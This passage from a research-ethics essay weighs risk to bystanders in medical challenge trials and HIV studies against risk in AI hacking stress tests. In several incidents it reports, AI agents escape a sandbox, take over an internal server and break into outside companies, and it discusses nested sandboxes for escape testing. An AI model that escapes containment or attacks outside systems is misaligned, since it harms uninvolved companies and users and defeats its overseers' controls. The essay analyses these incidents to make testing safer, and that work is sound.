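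Ethics boards use this idea mainly to protect people who cannot consent, such as children. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, asks why the risks of daily life should set the limit for research that offers children no medical benefit, and first rejects three alternatives. The risks of a routine medical check-up are a poor guide because the check-up is meant to benefit the child. The risks of charity work avoid that problem, but babies do no charity work, so the rule would exclude them from research. The risks parents take in raising a child vary too much between families. Binik's example is James Mill, who had his son John Stuart learning Greek at three. John Stuart became a great philosopher, but he blamed his father's training for the depression he suffered by the age of twenty.

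Binik defends daily risks as part of a reasonable trade-off between personal safety and the ability to pursue a meaningful life. A parent may let a child cycle to a friend's house, although the child would be safer at home. Part of this argument applies to bystanders, who, like children, haven't consented. If a risk is too small to justify keeping a child indoors, it is hard to call imposing it on an adult a grave wrong. But the child gets to see a friend, while a bystander to a hacking test usually gets nothing in return for a risk added to those of daily life. People can reasonably accept small risks for things they care about, but that doesn't entitle strangers to impose risks of the same size on them.

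It also matters whose daily life sets the limit. If the limit is based on the daily risks of the people exposed, researchers may impose more risk on those whose lives are already dangerous. Using the daily risks of an average healthy person in safe surroundings avoids this, but it may forbid a study that adds almost nothing to the dangers people already face.

This dispute has practical consequences where a disease is already common. Some experts interviewed for *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* thought that a small extra risk of infection hardly mattered in such places. Another scientist replied that it was "a drop in the ocean that can result in death", and that researchers could prevent it. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings*, are wary of using a high background risk to justify adding more when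 that background risk reflects injustice. They consider the amount of risk added by the research crucial. They were writing about volunteers, but their point applies at least as strongly to bystanders, who never volunteered.

It applies to hacking tests too. A tester shouldn't excuse one more break-in attempt as part of a company's ordinary life just because criminals constantly probe computers on the internet. In the same way, living in an area with many burglars doesn't give researchers permission to try your door.

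The ordinary-life standard has a further weakness when a test exposes many people, because it limits the risk to each person but not the total risk. If a test gave each of a million people an extra 1 in 300,000 chance of dying, no one would face more than the risk of a car ride, but the expected number of deaths would be about three. A near-zero limit on the test's total risk would forbid such a test.

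### Numbers proposed as ceilings

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues collect many of the figures in this debate in a 2026 paper that compares ways of setting risk limits for challenge trials. The figures are for risk of death, except the last.

| Ceiling or comparator | Risk | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary car ride | up to 0.0003% | 1 in 300,000 |
| Road accidents in the UK, one year | 0.0025% | 1 in 40,000 |
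| Firefighting, per fire | 0.0034% | 1 in 29,000 |
| Military service, one year | 0.038% | 1 in 2,700 |
| Living organ donation | 0.03% to 0.5% | 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 200 |
| Car crashes in the US, lifetime | 1.1% | 1 in 95 |
| David Resnik's ceiling for serious harm, such as death or permanent disability | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Most of these figures concern people who consent. Organ donors choose to have the operation, and Resnik proposed the 1% ceiling for study participants. Applied to bystanders, that ceiling would let a test that exposed 500 people seriously harm about five of them. For research without consent, Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues list minimal risk as the cap and offer the car ride as one benchmark for it.

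Even a ceiling based on the risk of driving varies widely with the period chosen. The lifetime risk is more than 3,000 times the risk of one ride. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues suggest that lifetime risk may be the better comparator for a challenge trial, because a volunteer will probably take part only once. That reasoning doesn't apply to bystanders to AI tests, because laboratories run tests all year and many of those tests could reach the same popular website. If each of 10,000 runs had a 1 in 300,000 chance of seriously harming the site's users, the combined chance would be about 1 in 30.

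A study's risk can also change enough to cross a fixed ceiling. In 2021 the charity 1Day Sooner estimated the risk of death for a healthy volunteer in a Covid-19 challenge trial at about 1 in 10,000. By 2025 the virus was much less deadly, and the bioethicists Nir Eyal and David Wendler estimated the risk at about 1 in 540,000, lower than that of a car ride. AI tests may instead become riskier as models become more capable.

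### How challenge trials get close to zero

Researchers rely most on quarantine. Its main drawback is that it conflicts with volunteers' normal right to leave a study at any time. Shah and colleagues proposed that when a volunteer withdraws, researchers should stop collecting data but could keep the volunteer confined for as long as others were at risk. They compared this with quarantine in a pandemic. The confinement must be necessary and the least restrictive way to protect the public, and the volunteer must be able to challenge it.

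Researchers can also choose a milder strain. In a dengue trial that Scientific American describes, Durbin's team gave 21 people an experimental vaccine and 20 a placebo, and six months later injected all of them with a weakened dengue virus. The virus turned up in the blood of everyone who had received the placebo and nobody who had received the vaccine, so a weakened virus can still give a clear answer. But results from the chosen strain can mislead. The malaria vaccine RTS,S did well in challenge trials and less well in large field trials, and critics said that the strains in the challenge trials did not represent the parasite's diversity.

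The right site for a trial depends on how the disease spreads. A city without the mosquitoes that carry malaria is ideal for a malaria trial. Diarrhoeal diseases can spread to neighbours through sewage where sanitation is poor, so researchers in Thailand have kept volunteers on wards. The panel warned against running Zika trials in places where the outbreak had ended but mosquitoes that can carry the virus remained, because a trial there could start a new outbreak.

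Where some risk remains, Jamrozik and Selgelid suggest that health authorities could monitor infections in the surrounding area and compare the pathogens' genes with those of the trial's strain. This is expensive and detects harm only after it has happened, but researchers would learn whether the trial had infected bystanders.

### What an AI test would have to show

The Zika panel put the burden of proof on the researchers. Before infecting anyone, they had to show that the virus was unlikely to reach bystanders, and the panel treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. Under an equivalent rule for AI stress tests, before beginning elicitation, testers would have to show that containment holds.

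Building a secure sandbox is hard because it has to contain the model at full strength, and testers don't know how strong that is until they have elicited it. Trying out the sandbox on a model that still has its safeguards gives only weak evidence that it will hold once they are removed.

The best way around the problem is to test in steps. Testers could start with machines that have no physical or wireless connection to the outside, so that the model has no network to exploit. Human experts and weaker models could then attack the sandbox. After that, the model itself could try to escape into a second sandbox surrounding the first, as Anthropic now recommends to outside testers. The testers would increase elicitation gradually and stop if the model got out of the inner sandbox.

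Choosing safer targets is like choosing a milder strain. The internet's naming rules reserve some endings, such as .test, so that no company can register them. If the fictional company in Anthropic's exercise had used such an ending, the model might not have attacked the real company with a similar name. Testers could also copy the rule that volunteers go home only when free of the virus, by checking each machine for stolen credentials and code the model had left behind before reconnecting it.

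By this standard, AISI should not have run its July 2026 exercise, which gave models open internet access. OpenAI's hacking test might have met the standard at first, because its sandbox was supposed to have no way out. It no longer did by July 7, when OpenAI restarted the test after agents had taken over an internal server.

### Whether near zero is attainable

One objection is that no study is free of risk. A volunteer can slip out of the ward, and a technician can plug in the wrong cable. Defenders can answer that their view allows tiny risks, which people impose on each other all the time, for example whenever they drive past a pedestrian.

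That answer is useful only if "near zero" has a definite meaning. Otherwise one tester could apply it to a risk of 1 in 1,000 and another to 1 in a million. The panel used the malaria and dengue trials as its benchmark, but it described the risk of local transmission in those trials as "very low" and gave no figure. In practice, then, the benchmark is a set of precautions rather than a measured level of risk.

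This may be good enough for an ethics board, which can check whether volunteers stayed until their tests were negative much more easily than it can check a probability of 1 in a million. It works less well for AI, because someone would have to keep revising the list as models improved.

### A ceiling that ignores the benefit

A fixed ceiling on risk can also block research that would save many of the people the ceiling is meant to protect. The panel wanted to protect fetuses from Zika, and a vaccine would also protect them. Suppose a trial had a 1 in 2,400 chance of causing a birth defect, the higher of the two rough estimates above, and sped up a vaccine enough to prevent 1,000 infections in pregnancy. At the lower rate of 6%, that would prevent about 60 birth defects, but a ceiling below 1 in 2,400 would still rule out the trial.

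Defenders can reply that a ceiling usually delays research rather than ending it, and the Zika trial eventually went ahead. Five years is a long delay, but the ceiling was probably not the main cause. The panel had also doubted the benefit, and commercial interest in a Zika vaccine fell considerably after the 2016 peak, according to *Peculiarities of Zika Immunity and Vaccine Development*.

They can also reply that researchers can often pay for more safety. If a trial is as valuable as its supporters believe, it should be worth the cost of a longer quarantine. This is a good answer when money is the only obstacle, but not when containment would spoil the result, as it might in an AI test that needs the open internet to be realistic.

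In such a case, anyone who holds to a fixed ceiling must accept that some very valuable tests should not take place. The Zika panel was not quite so firm. Shah and colleagues wrote that if the epidemic became uncontrolled in many more regions, the threat might justify "extraordinary risks in research", but they did not say whether that included risks to bystanders.

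## The view that risk to bystanders must be in proportion to the benefit

Helen Frowe, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argues in *Bystanders, Risks, and Consent* (2020) that the more good researchers can expect from a study, the more risk they may impose on people outside it. She thinks ceilings like the Zika panel's are the wrong kind of rule. Her view, the ratio account, would let a trial that might save thousands of lives impose risks that would be unacceptable in a trial of a slightly better cough syrup.

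### Why the benefit should count

Ambulance drivers follow something like the principle that risk to bystanders must be in proportion to the benefit. A driver may go through a red light to reach someone having a heart attack, even though this puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent. The driver may not do the same to get home for dinner. A rule that ignored the purpose of the trip would have to allow both or forbid both.

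A fixed ceiling on research risk has the same problem. It can block a study that would have spared people a serious disease, and those people did not consent to the disease either. The philosopher Jonathan Herington made a related point at an American government workshop, summarised in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), that cancelling a challenge trial because it is too risky may move the risk to people living with the disease.

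Frowe also argues that researchers may sometimes expose people to a significant risk of serious harm without their consent. Her argument depends on the difference between using someone and harming someone as a side effect. Researchers who infect a volunteer to learn from the infection are using that person's body, which is very hard to justify without consent. If the volunteer then infects a neighbour, that harm is a side effect, because the researchers learn nothing from it. Frowe holds that harm caused as a side effect is easier to justify, so the neighbour's lack of consent is less of an obstacle.

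Philosophers often illustrate this difference with a runaway trolley. Most people think you may divert the trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Far fewer think you may push someone in front of it to save the five. One person dies in both cases, but in the second you use that person's body to stop the trolley.

The trolley is already a threat before anyone touches the switch, whereas researchers create the hazard themselves, and this difference can matter a great deal. Most people would condemn a driver who ran over a stranger to reach five drowning swimmers in time, even though the death would be a side effect. But researchers impose a chance of harm rather than a certain death, as speeding ambulances do, and most people accept those. Frowe's argument is therefore more convincing for small risks of serious harm than for large ones.

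In some AI tests, it is also harder to tell whether bystanders are being harmed as a side effect or used as part of the test. OpenAI wanted its models confined, so the attack on Hugging Face was plainly a side effect. AISI gave models access to the open internet to make its test realistic, and the internet is realistic partly because real people and companies are on it. A tester who left those people and companies within reach to see whether a model would attack them would be using them much as researchers use a volunteer. AISI did not intend that, but anyone who knew what happened and repeated its exercise unchanged would come close to doing it.

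### How large the benefit must be

Research codes are vague about the proportion they require. According to *Making Risk-Benefit Assessments of Medical Research Protocols* (2004), some require that the benefits "outweigh" the risks, others require a favourable ratio, and the American regulations require only that the risks be "reasonable".

The simplest version would allow a study whenever its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Few people would accept this for deaths, because it would let researchers cause 100 deaths among bystanders to prevent 101 elsewhere. A stricter version requires the expected benefit to be at least *k* times the expected harm, where *k* is greater than 1 but has no agreed value. If *k* is 5, a study must be expected to prevent at least five deaths for each one it is expected to cause.

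The ratio is also a poor way to choose between two tests that both pass. Suppose one has an expected harm of $1,000 and an expected benefit of $100,000, and the other has an expected harm of $1 million and an expected benefit of $10 million. The first has a ratio ten times better, but the second does far more good overall. A tester needs to compare the extra benefit of the riskier test with its extra harm.

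### Reasonable risk instead of minimal risk

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer and ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, was a member of the Zika panel but later argued for a looser standard than near-zero risk. At the 2021 workshop, she began by comparing bystanders with people whom researchers enrol in studies without their consent. American rules sometimes allow this, but normally only when the participants face no more than minimal risk. A near-zero cap would give bystanders more protection than these participants get, and Fernandez Lynch saw no good reason for the difference.

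She then looked for cases where the rules allow more than minimal risk without the person's own consent. Researchers may test emergency treatments on patients who cannot respond, relatives may consent for an incapacitated adult, and a pregnant woman may join a study that affects her fetus. Fernandez Lynch thought all three were poor analogies for bystanders. Comparisons within research therefore led her to a limit of minimal risk.

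The law is more permissive about imposing risk on others outside research. Under American tort law, which covers harms people do to each other, someone who accidentally injures a stranger is negligent only if they behaved unreasonably. Drivers and builders impose more than minimal risk on others every day without asking for consent. As OHRP summarises the talk, a reasonable person considers the social value of their activity and of what it endangers, whether there is a safer way to do it, and whether the people at risk could avoid the harm.

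The choice between the two standards depends on whether research should be treated differently from other risky activities. If it should, bystanders should get the same protection as non-consenting participants. If not, the "reasonable" standard should apply to research too. Fernandez Lynch leans towards treating research like other risky activities, but she presents her case as preliminary and leaves open how often the two standards would lead to different decisions.

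The case for special protections is weaker for AI stress tests than for medical research. Those protections grew largely out of doctors' abuse of patients and prisoners, and a company whose server a model breaks into is in a different position. But a stress test may still fall short of the "reasonable" standard, because its bystanders can do little to protect themselves. A small company may be ready for a criminal with a stolen password but is unlikely to be ready for 700 cooperating agents. Seema Shah, the lead author of the Zika panel's report, argued at the workshop that unusual risks call for more caution than common ones, since people don't know to guard against them.

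Several members of the Zika panel, including Shah and Fernandez Lynch, later signed recommendations on Covid-19 challenge trials that were less strict about bystanders. The recommendations followed the ratio account in requiring that risks be reasonable given the trials' social value, but they also required risks to be as low as researchers could reasonably make them and below an upper limit.

### The negligence formula

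The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board.

Hand answered that people have a duty to take a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Because the harbour was crowded and boats were constantly being moved, Hand thought it fair to expect someone on board during working hours.

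Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P should be the reduction in probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacking test has a 10% chance of causing a $2 million breach. A monitor costing $100,000 would cut the chance to 2%. That would prevent 0.08 × $2 million = $160,000 of expected harm, which is more than the monitor costs, so the tester is obliged to install it. A second monitor at the same price would cut the chance from 2% to 1%, preventing only $20,000 of expected harm, so the tester may do without it. A standard of near-zero risk might require both.

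By this formula, testers in 2026 skipped precautions they should have taken. Using a reserved domain name for the fictional company in Anthropic's exercise would have cost almost nothing. Paying staff to watch AISI's July exercise as it ran would have cost thousands of pounds, which is small compared with the risk from models that had open internet access and no filters.

The formula has two weaknesses as a guide to stress tests. First, B includes the tester's private costs, so a developer could count a delayed product launch as a reason to skip a precaution. An ethics board would give the delay no weight, because it counts only benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge. Second, the formula applies only to precautions, so a tester could satisfy it while running a test that was never worth running.

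### How an ethics board weighs risk and benefit

American ethics boards take two steps under the federal rules. They rarely review AI stress tests, but testers could use the same method.

A board first checks that the researchers have minimised the risk. It asks whether the design is scientifically sound and free of unnecessary risk, and whether the researchers could use procedures that participants are already having. If a patient needs a blood test anyway, the researchers can take a little extra blood then and avoid a second needle. The board can't require the lowest possible risk, because that would always mean not doing the study.

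The board then asks whether the remaining risks are reasonable given any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. Members have no formula for this, so they discuss the study and vote, and two competent boards can disagree.

A study usually includes several procedures, and the large benefit of one can make it easy to overlook that another is pointless. Suppose researchers offer patients a promising cancer drug and also take a biopsy solely for research. The trial as a whole may be good for the patients, but the researchers could give them the drug without the biopsy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the biopsy needs its own justification.

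Component analysis, a method from the ethicists Charles Weijer and Paul Miller, deals with this by separating the procedures in a study that are meant to treat the patient from those that serve only the research. Experts must be uncertain whether a treatment procedure is better or worse than the alternatives. For a research procedure, the board checks that the researchers have minimised the risk and that the knowledge gained justifies the risk that remains.

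Sorting the procedures can be difficult, since a scan may both guide treatment and provide data. The net-risks test, from David Wendler and Franklin Miller, avoids the sorting. For every procedure, the board compares the risks to a participant with the benefits to that participant and with the available alternatives. Any risk that the participant's own benefits don't justify is a net risk. The board asks whether each net risk is low enough and whether the knowledge from that procedure justifies it. It then checks that the study's combined net risks are not excessive.

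Bystanders usually get no direct benefit from a study, so nearly all of their risk is net risk. It is still useful to assess each procedure in a stress test separately. AISI's July exercise combined hacking tasks, disabled filters and open internet access. The tasks and disabled filters may have been well worth their risk inside a sealed environment. Internet access created most of the danger to outsiders, so AISI needed to show what it would learn from that access alone.

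A procedure can also pose a net risk by making something else more dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an experimental cancer drug that weakens the other drugs a patient takes. Running hacking tests on shared equipment can have a similar effect. Once OpenAI's agents had control of a shared internal server, other work that depended on it was less secure.

### The rule against counting long-range effects

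Under the American rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the research risks they are responsible for. Without this sensible limit, a board could block a study of drug use because its members disliked what politicians might do with the findings.

According to Shah's talk at the workshop, people read the rule in two ways. Some take it to exclude risks to bystanders altogether, while others think it only separates ethics review from policy analysis. On the first reading, a board reviewing OpenAI's hacking test would have to ignore the danger to Hugging Face, which would be absurd. The second reading makes more sense, because a break-in during a test is an immediate effect of running the test, not of how anyone later applies the results.

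Even on the second reading, the rule fits AI stress tests poorly, because most of a test's value and some of its danger come from what people do with the result. A report on how testers got a model to hack could help both defenders and criminals, and a developer could use the findings to build a more capable hacking model.

The rule excludes only long-range *risks*, so a board that followed it literally could count the future attacks a test might prevent and ignore those it might assist. That would bias the decision towards running the test. A board for AI tests should count both, but could still refuse to consider whether its members like the policies that might follow.

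### A worked example

*Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* (Rohrig, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate a benefit. It estimates how many lives a challenge trial could save over ten years by speeding up a better vaccine. The middle estimate assumes a 25% chance of getting the vaccine four years sooner, a 30-percentage-point fall in mortality risk, vaccination of 80% of people in affected regions and 1.1 million tuberculosis deaths a year. Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 1.1 million = 264,000 lives.

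A similar calculation works for an AI stress test. The figures here are invented, except for the breach rate, which is about what Anthropic's July review found. A laboratory plans 10,000 runs of a hacking test. It expects 4 breaches of outside systems per 100,000 runs, or 0.4 breaches in total. If each breach costs the victims $2 million, the expected harm is 0.4 × $2 million = $0.8 million. The laboratory also estimates a 1% chance that the results will prevent a future attack costing $500 million, so the expected benefit is $5 million. This is about 6 times the expected harm, so the stress test passes comfortably.

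Now suppose that one breach in 1,000 is a disaster costing $10 billion, perhaps because the model gets into a payment network. This adds 0.4 × 0.001 × $10 billion = $4 million to the expected harm, bringing it to $4.8 million. The test still passes if benefits only have to exceed harms, but it fails if *k* is 2.

The laboratory should also consider how much it could learn from a safer test. Suppose it could run the same tasks in a sealed environment at the same cost, with almost no risk to outsiders, and get 90% of the information. If the benefit falls in proportion, the sealed test is worth $4.5 million. The open test then adds only $0.5 million of benefit for $4.8 million of harm, so it falls far short of the proportionality requirement.

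| Comparison | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open test, ordinary breaches only | $0.8 million | $5 million | +$4.2 million |
| Open test, with a rare disaster | $4.8 million | $5 million | +$0.2 million |
| What the open test adds to a sealed one | $4.8 million | $0.5 million | −$4.3 million |

The open test would fail this last comparison even without the disaster, since $0.8 million is more than $0.5 million. The negligence formula gives the same answer, because the burden of sealing the test is the $0.5 million of lost information, which is less than the $4.8 million of harm that sealing prevents. The laboratory could justify the open test only if the sealed one cost at least $4.3 million more to run.

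The 90% is the most questionable number in the example. If the model has a dangerous ability that appears only on the real internet, the missing 10% of the information could be the part that matters most, and the sealed test might lose much more than 10% of the benefit.

Rohrig and colleagues face the same choice with tuberculosis. Infecting volunteers with a fully virulent strain would be the most realistic test, but the infection could return long after the trial, with a slight risk of spreading to others. The bacterium in the existing vaccine is more than 99% genetically identical to the dangerous one and is extremely unlikely to spread, but it lacks some of the genes that cause disease. Rohrig and colleagues see good reason to consider trials with weakened strains.

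### Testers estimate their own benefits

The 1% chance of preventing an attack comes from multiplying several guesses. For example, the laboratory might think there is a 20% chance that the test will find a new problem, a 50% chance that someone will act on it, and a 10% chance that this will prevent an attack that would otherwise have happened. An optimistic laboratory could raise these to 30%, 75% and 15% without any of them looking outrageous to a reviewer. The result would then be about 3.4%, and the expected benefit would rise from $5 million to $17 million.

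Even conscientious estimates vary widely. Rohrig and colleagues' highest estimate for the tuberculosis trial, 1.1 million lives, is about 42 times their lowest, 26,400. They acknowledge using simple probabilities because nobody had modelled the question rigorously. Some of them were at the campaign group 1Day Sooner. The World Health Organization, by contrast, thought it unclear whether the risks of such trials could ever be justified, despite their substantial potential benefits.

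Defenders of the ratio account can reply that a bad estimate is a reason to get a better one. Before a test, a laboratory could write down which decision the result might change. For example, it could say that it will delay a release if the model solves a certain share of the tasks. If it can't name any such decision, reviewers should count little or no benefit. This would catch careless exaggeration, but a determined laboratory could still name a decision it didn't intend to change.

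A more radical reply is to weigh benefits when setting a general limit on risk, rather than test by test. A laboratory then couldn't exceed the limit by citing the benefit of its own test. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* argues that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, have strong reasons to respect the usual rules of research ethics, partly because those rules sustain public trust. If laboratories usually overestimate the value of their own tests, a firm limit might also do more good than letting each laboratory weigh the benefits itself.

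A developer may also be claiming credit for preventing harm that it would cause itself. Researchers who study Zika did not create the disease, and it will go on infecting people whether or not they study it. But if the $500 million attack would use the developer's own model, the developer could prevent it by not releasing the model. The benefit of the test is then that the developer can release the model more safely, and the public may gain much less from that than $500 million times 1%. This objection is weaker against a government institute, which usually doesn't decide whether a model goes on sale. It is also weaker if criminals will soon get the same ability from another company's model, since the results may help people defend against attacks that use either model.

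OpenAI never meant to release one of the two models in its July test, so the public had little to gain from quick results for that model. Restarting the test on July 7 therefore seems unlikely to pass even the ratio account.

### The winners and losers are different people

In the worked example, the $0.8 million of expected harm falls on a few companies and their customers, while the $5 million of benefit is spread over everyone who might have suffered the future attack. Adding up dollars also understates some losses. A $2 million breach is a nuisance to a large technology company, but it could put a small one out of business. Herington pointed out at the workshop that people outside a study differ in how well they can protect themselves, and that risks and benefits may be unevenly distributed.

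Cancelling a test can also harm people. If a laboratory never discovers that its model is an expert hacker, the victims of the resulting attacks won't have consented either. This can justify putting bystanders at risk, but only when the test is necessary. It doesn't justify harming a small company to get information that a sealed test would have provided.

Frowe also considers whether a study may impose more risk on a bystander who stands to benefit from it. People who live near a malaria vaccine trial in a country with malaria may later get the vaccine, which gives them some return for the risk. Internet users as a whole may benefit from better-tested AI models, but the benefit to any one of them is tiny compared with the harm of having their chat history stolen. A large total benefit doesn't settle whether that harm is fair to the person who suffers it.

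### Rare disasters dominate the sum

The $10 billion disaster has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening during the 10,000 runs, but it accounts for five-sixths of the expected harm. The verdict is therefore very sensitive to the share of breaches that become disasters, which nobody knows. If that share were one in 900 instead of one in 1,000, the expected harm would rise to about $5.2 million and the test would fail. It would also fail if the chance of preventing the future attack were 0.9% instead of 1%.

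Experience will not settle how often a breach is a disaster, because nobody should want enough breaches to find out. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one breach in 1,000 is a disaster would take about 3,000 breaches without one.

Speculation can inflate the benefit just as easily. A laboratory could claim that its test has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. That would add $100 million to the expected benefit, more than 20 times the expected harm in the example. No reviewer could show that the true chance was one in a billion.

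The best reply is to calculate the result under a range of assumptions and treat a narrow pass as a failure. If a test passes with a cautious estimate of the benefit and a pessimistic estimate of the harm, the verdict doesn't depend on whether one breach in 900 or one in 1,000 is a disaster. The open test in the example would not pass, while the sealed one probably would. Someone still has to decide how pessimistic to be, and for some disasters no range of estimates may be reliable.

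### Benefits large enough to justify almost anything

Even if every estimate were correct, the ratio account could permit too much. In *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, Segal and Wendler (2024) imagine a study that enrols ten consenting adults, gives each a 50% chance of dying, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. About five people would die. If success would do more good than saving 50,000 lives, the expected benefit would exceed the expected harm. Segal and Wendler still think the study would be wrong, because the risk to each participant is too high. The case against it would be even stronger if the ten people had not agreed to take part.

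The tuberculosis trial raises the same problem with real estimates. At the lowest estimate of 26,400 lives saved, a simple comparison of benefit and harm would allow the trial to cause more than 20,000 bystander deaths. Even if *k* were 5, it would allow 5,280. Nobody proposes allowing deaths on this scale, and raising *k* further only lowers the limit.

Defenders can reply that researchers would always have a safer way to run such a trial, so the comparison with alternatives would rule out the deadly version. That is probably true of tuberculosis, but if no safer version happened to exist, the ratio account would again allow thousands of deaths. Rohrig and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating a favourable ratio as necessary but not sufficient to justify a trial.

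## Whether bystanders must consent

Research ethics usually treats a participant's consent as a condition that no benefit can override. Researchers may not force people into a study so painful that nobody would agree to join it, even if the results would save many lives. If the same condition protects bystanders, a tester who has reduced the risk to them and shown that the benefit is much larger still needs their consent.

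### Why participants must consent

*Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* says that many people trace the consent condition to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and not as mere means. A researcher who secretly infects a patient to see what happens treats the patient like laboratory equipment. If the patient agrees, the project becomes partly the patient's own.

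Consent also has practical uses. At the 2021 workshop that OHRP summarised, Shah said consent protects people's interests and makes research more transparent and trustworthy. People who know about a risk can refuse it or take precautions.

The practical reasons apply to bystanders too, since a volunteer's neighbour has just as much interest in staying healthy. Kant's reason is harder to extend to the neighbour, because any harm to them would be a side effect, which Frowe distinguishes from using a person.

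### Walen's argument

The philosopher Alec Walen draws on the same distinction in *Using, risking, and consent* (2020). He argues that researchers use their subjects as a means of conducting the study and achieving whatever good would justify the risk, and that using people this way normally requires their consent if the risk to them is substantial. He adds that researchers often endanger bystanders without using them, and concludes that researchers need consent from bystanders less often than from subjects, even when the risk is similar.

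Two cases help in assessing the second premise. Suppose an influenza trial would give two people the same 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Researchers want to infect one of them, who refuses. The other lives next door to a willing volunteer and refuses to accept the risk of catching the infection. If the researchers respect the first refusal, they lose only that person's participation and can look for someone else. If they respect the second, they may have to cancel the trial, even though every participant has agreed to it. The neighbour is claiming a say over what other people do with their own bodies, and that claim needs more support than the first person's refusal to be infected.

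The neighbour can fairly reply that the researchers are the ones bringing the danger next door. A factory doesn't use the people who breathe its smoke, but they can still object to it. The strength of their objection depends partly on how bad the smoke is. A veto looks excessive for a 1 in 100,000 risk but not for a 1 in 10 risk. Walen's argument gives a good reason to deny bystanders the automatic veto that participants have, but it doesn't establish how much risk bystanders have to accept.

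It also matters how much of the research a refusal would stop. If the unwilling bystander is the volunteer's wife, the researchers can respect her refusal by enrolling someone else. She isn't being used any more than the neighbour is, but the trial would lose only one volunteer if she refused, whereas the neighbour's veto would stop the whole study.

### The case for equal protection

Fernandez Lynch starts from the premise that participants and bystanders are morally equal. An infection is just as bad for a volunteer's neighbour as for a volunteer, so she sees a preliminary case for protecting the two equally. Equal protection wouldn't always require bystanders' consent, because researchers may already expose some participants to minimal risk without consent.

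Her view conflicts with Walen's on larger risks. Suppose a trial would give a bystander a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, which is well above minimal risk. If bystanders deserve the same protection as participants, the researchers may not impose that risk without consent, whereas on Walen's view they sometimes may. At the workshop, Shah sided with equal protection. She saw no good moral distinction between the two groups when neither has consented, and thought harm to bystanders might be more worrying than harm to participants.

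The disagreement is about why it is wrong to experiment on people without their consent. Plausibly there are two reasons, that it endangers people and that it uses them. Danger alone doesn't explain why most people would object to secret experiments that pose no danger, and use alone doesn't explain why people endangered as a side effect can complain. If both reasons hold, a participant enrolled by force has both complaints and a bystander has only the complaint about danger, which supports Walen's claim that the cases differ. But that complaint may be enough to rule out a trial with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing the bystander.

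Official guidance hasn't settled whether bystanders must consent. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* reviewed guidelines, regulations and scholarship and found that some ignore bystanders, while others give them more protection than participants get.

The bioethicist Nir Eyal argues in *Study bystanders and ethical treatment of study participants* (2020) that thinking about bystanders can cast doubt on setting any upper limit on the risks participants may take. Suppose researchers could either isolate volunteers for months, at serious risk to their mental health, or send them home while they might still be infectious. A strict limit on risk to volunteers would rule out isolation and might lead the researchers to send them home. The limit would then protect volunteers who had agreed to the danger by endangering bystanders who hadn't.

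### Partners in HIV studies

In some studies the researchers can identify the bystanders, such as the sexual partners of participants in HIV cure trials. Modern drugs keep HIV at such low levels that people who reliably take them don't pass it on through sex. But no blood test can yet show whether someone is cured, so researchers testing a possible cure ask participants to stop taking the drugs, then check whether the virus returns. It nearly always does. In 11 such studies by a team in Barcelona, it returned in all 341 volunteers within 12 weeks, according to the HIV news service aidsmap. Participants can then pass it to their partners.

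Researchers can limit the danger by restarting the drugs as soon as the virus appears, but this would spoil studies of some treatments. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* (Eyal and Deeks, 2019) describes an experiment on monkeys in which the treatment worked only after several weeks of high virus levels, so restarting the drugs at the first sign of the virus would have hidden the treatment's success. Participants' partners get no direct benefit from such a study, and Eyal and Deeks wrote that the partners normally remained uninformed of the risk.

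Researchers have documented two infections. aidsmap's *HIV-positive participant in vaccine study passes virus to sexual partner* describes the first, which happened in France in 2014. A 59-year-old HIV activist who knew the subject well stopped his HIV treatment as part of a vaccine trial. His partner, a 44-year-old woman, went with him to study visits where staff discussed the risk and advised condoms. About a month after he stopped treatment, she developed symptoms of a new HIV infection, and her virus closely matched his.

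The second case came from a vaccine trial with 36 volunteers in Barcelona. The research team told a participant and his partner, both men, in detail about the need for protection, but the partner caught HIV during the roughly four weeks in which the participant was infectious. The team hadn't offered the partner pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that prevents infection, because access was still restricted in Spain. Lorna Leal, one of the doctors, later told aidsmap that there was "no reasonable justification" for not offering it.

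Both partners knew about the study, so the usual complaint that bystanders are uninformed doesn't apply, but information alone didn't keep them safe. Other infections may have gone untraced. Donn Colby, an HIV researcher who spoke at the workshop, pointed out that researchers are less likely to hear about infections in casual partners.

### Whether partners should have a veto

After the French case, in which a woman caught HIV because of a study she wasn't in, members of American community advisory boards called for trials to give participants' partners written information and help them get PrEP. In their letter, *Secondary HIV Infection and Mitigation in Cure-Related HIV Trials* (Dee, Boone and colleagues, 2019), they also complained that the published case report contained enough personal detail to identify the couple, apparently without their consent.

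Later trials have offered partners more. In *The RIO trial*, a study of long-acting antibodies, staff were to counsel partners as well as participants and give them access to PrEP and condoms. The French team proposed PrEP for its future trials, but warned in *A Randomized Placebo-Controlled Efficacy Study of a Prime Boost Therapeutic Vaccination Strategy* that there was no clear evidence on how well it works when the virus rebounds to high levels.

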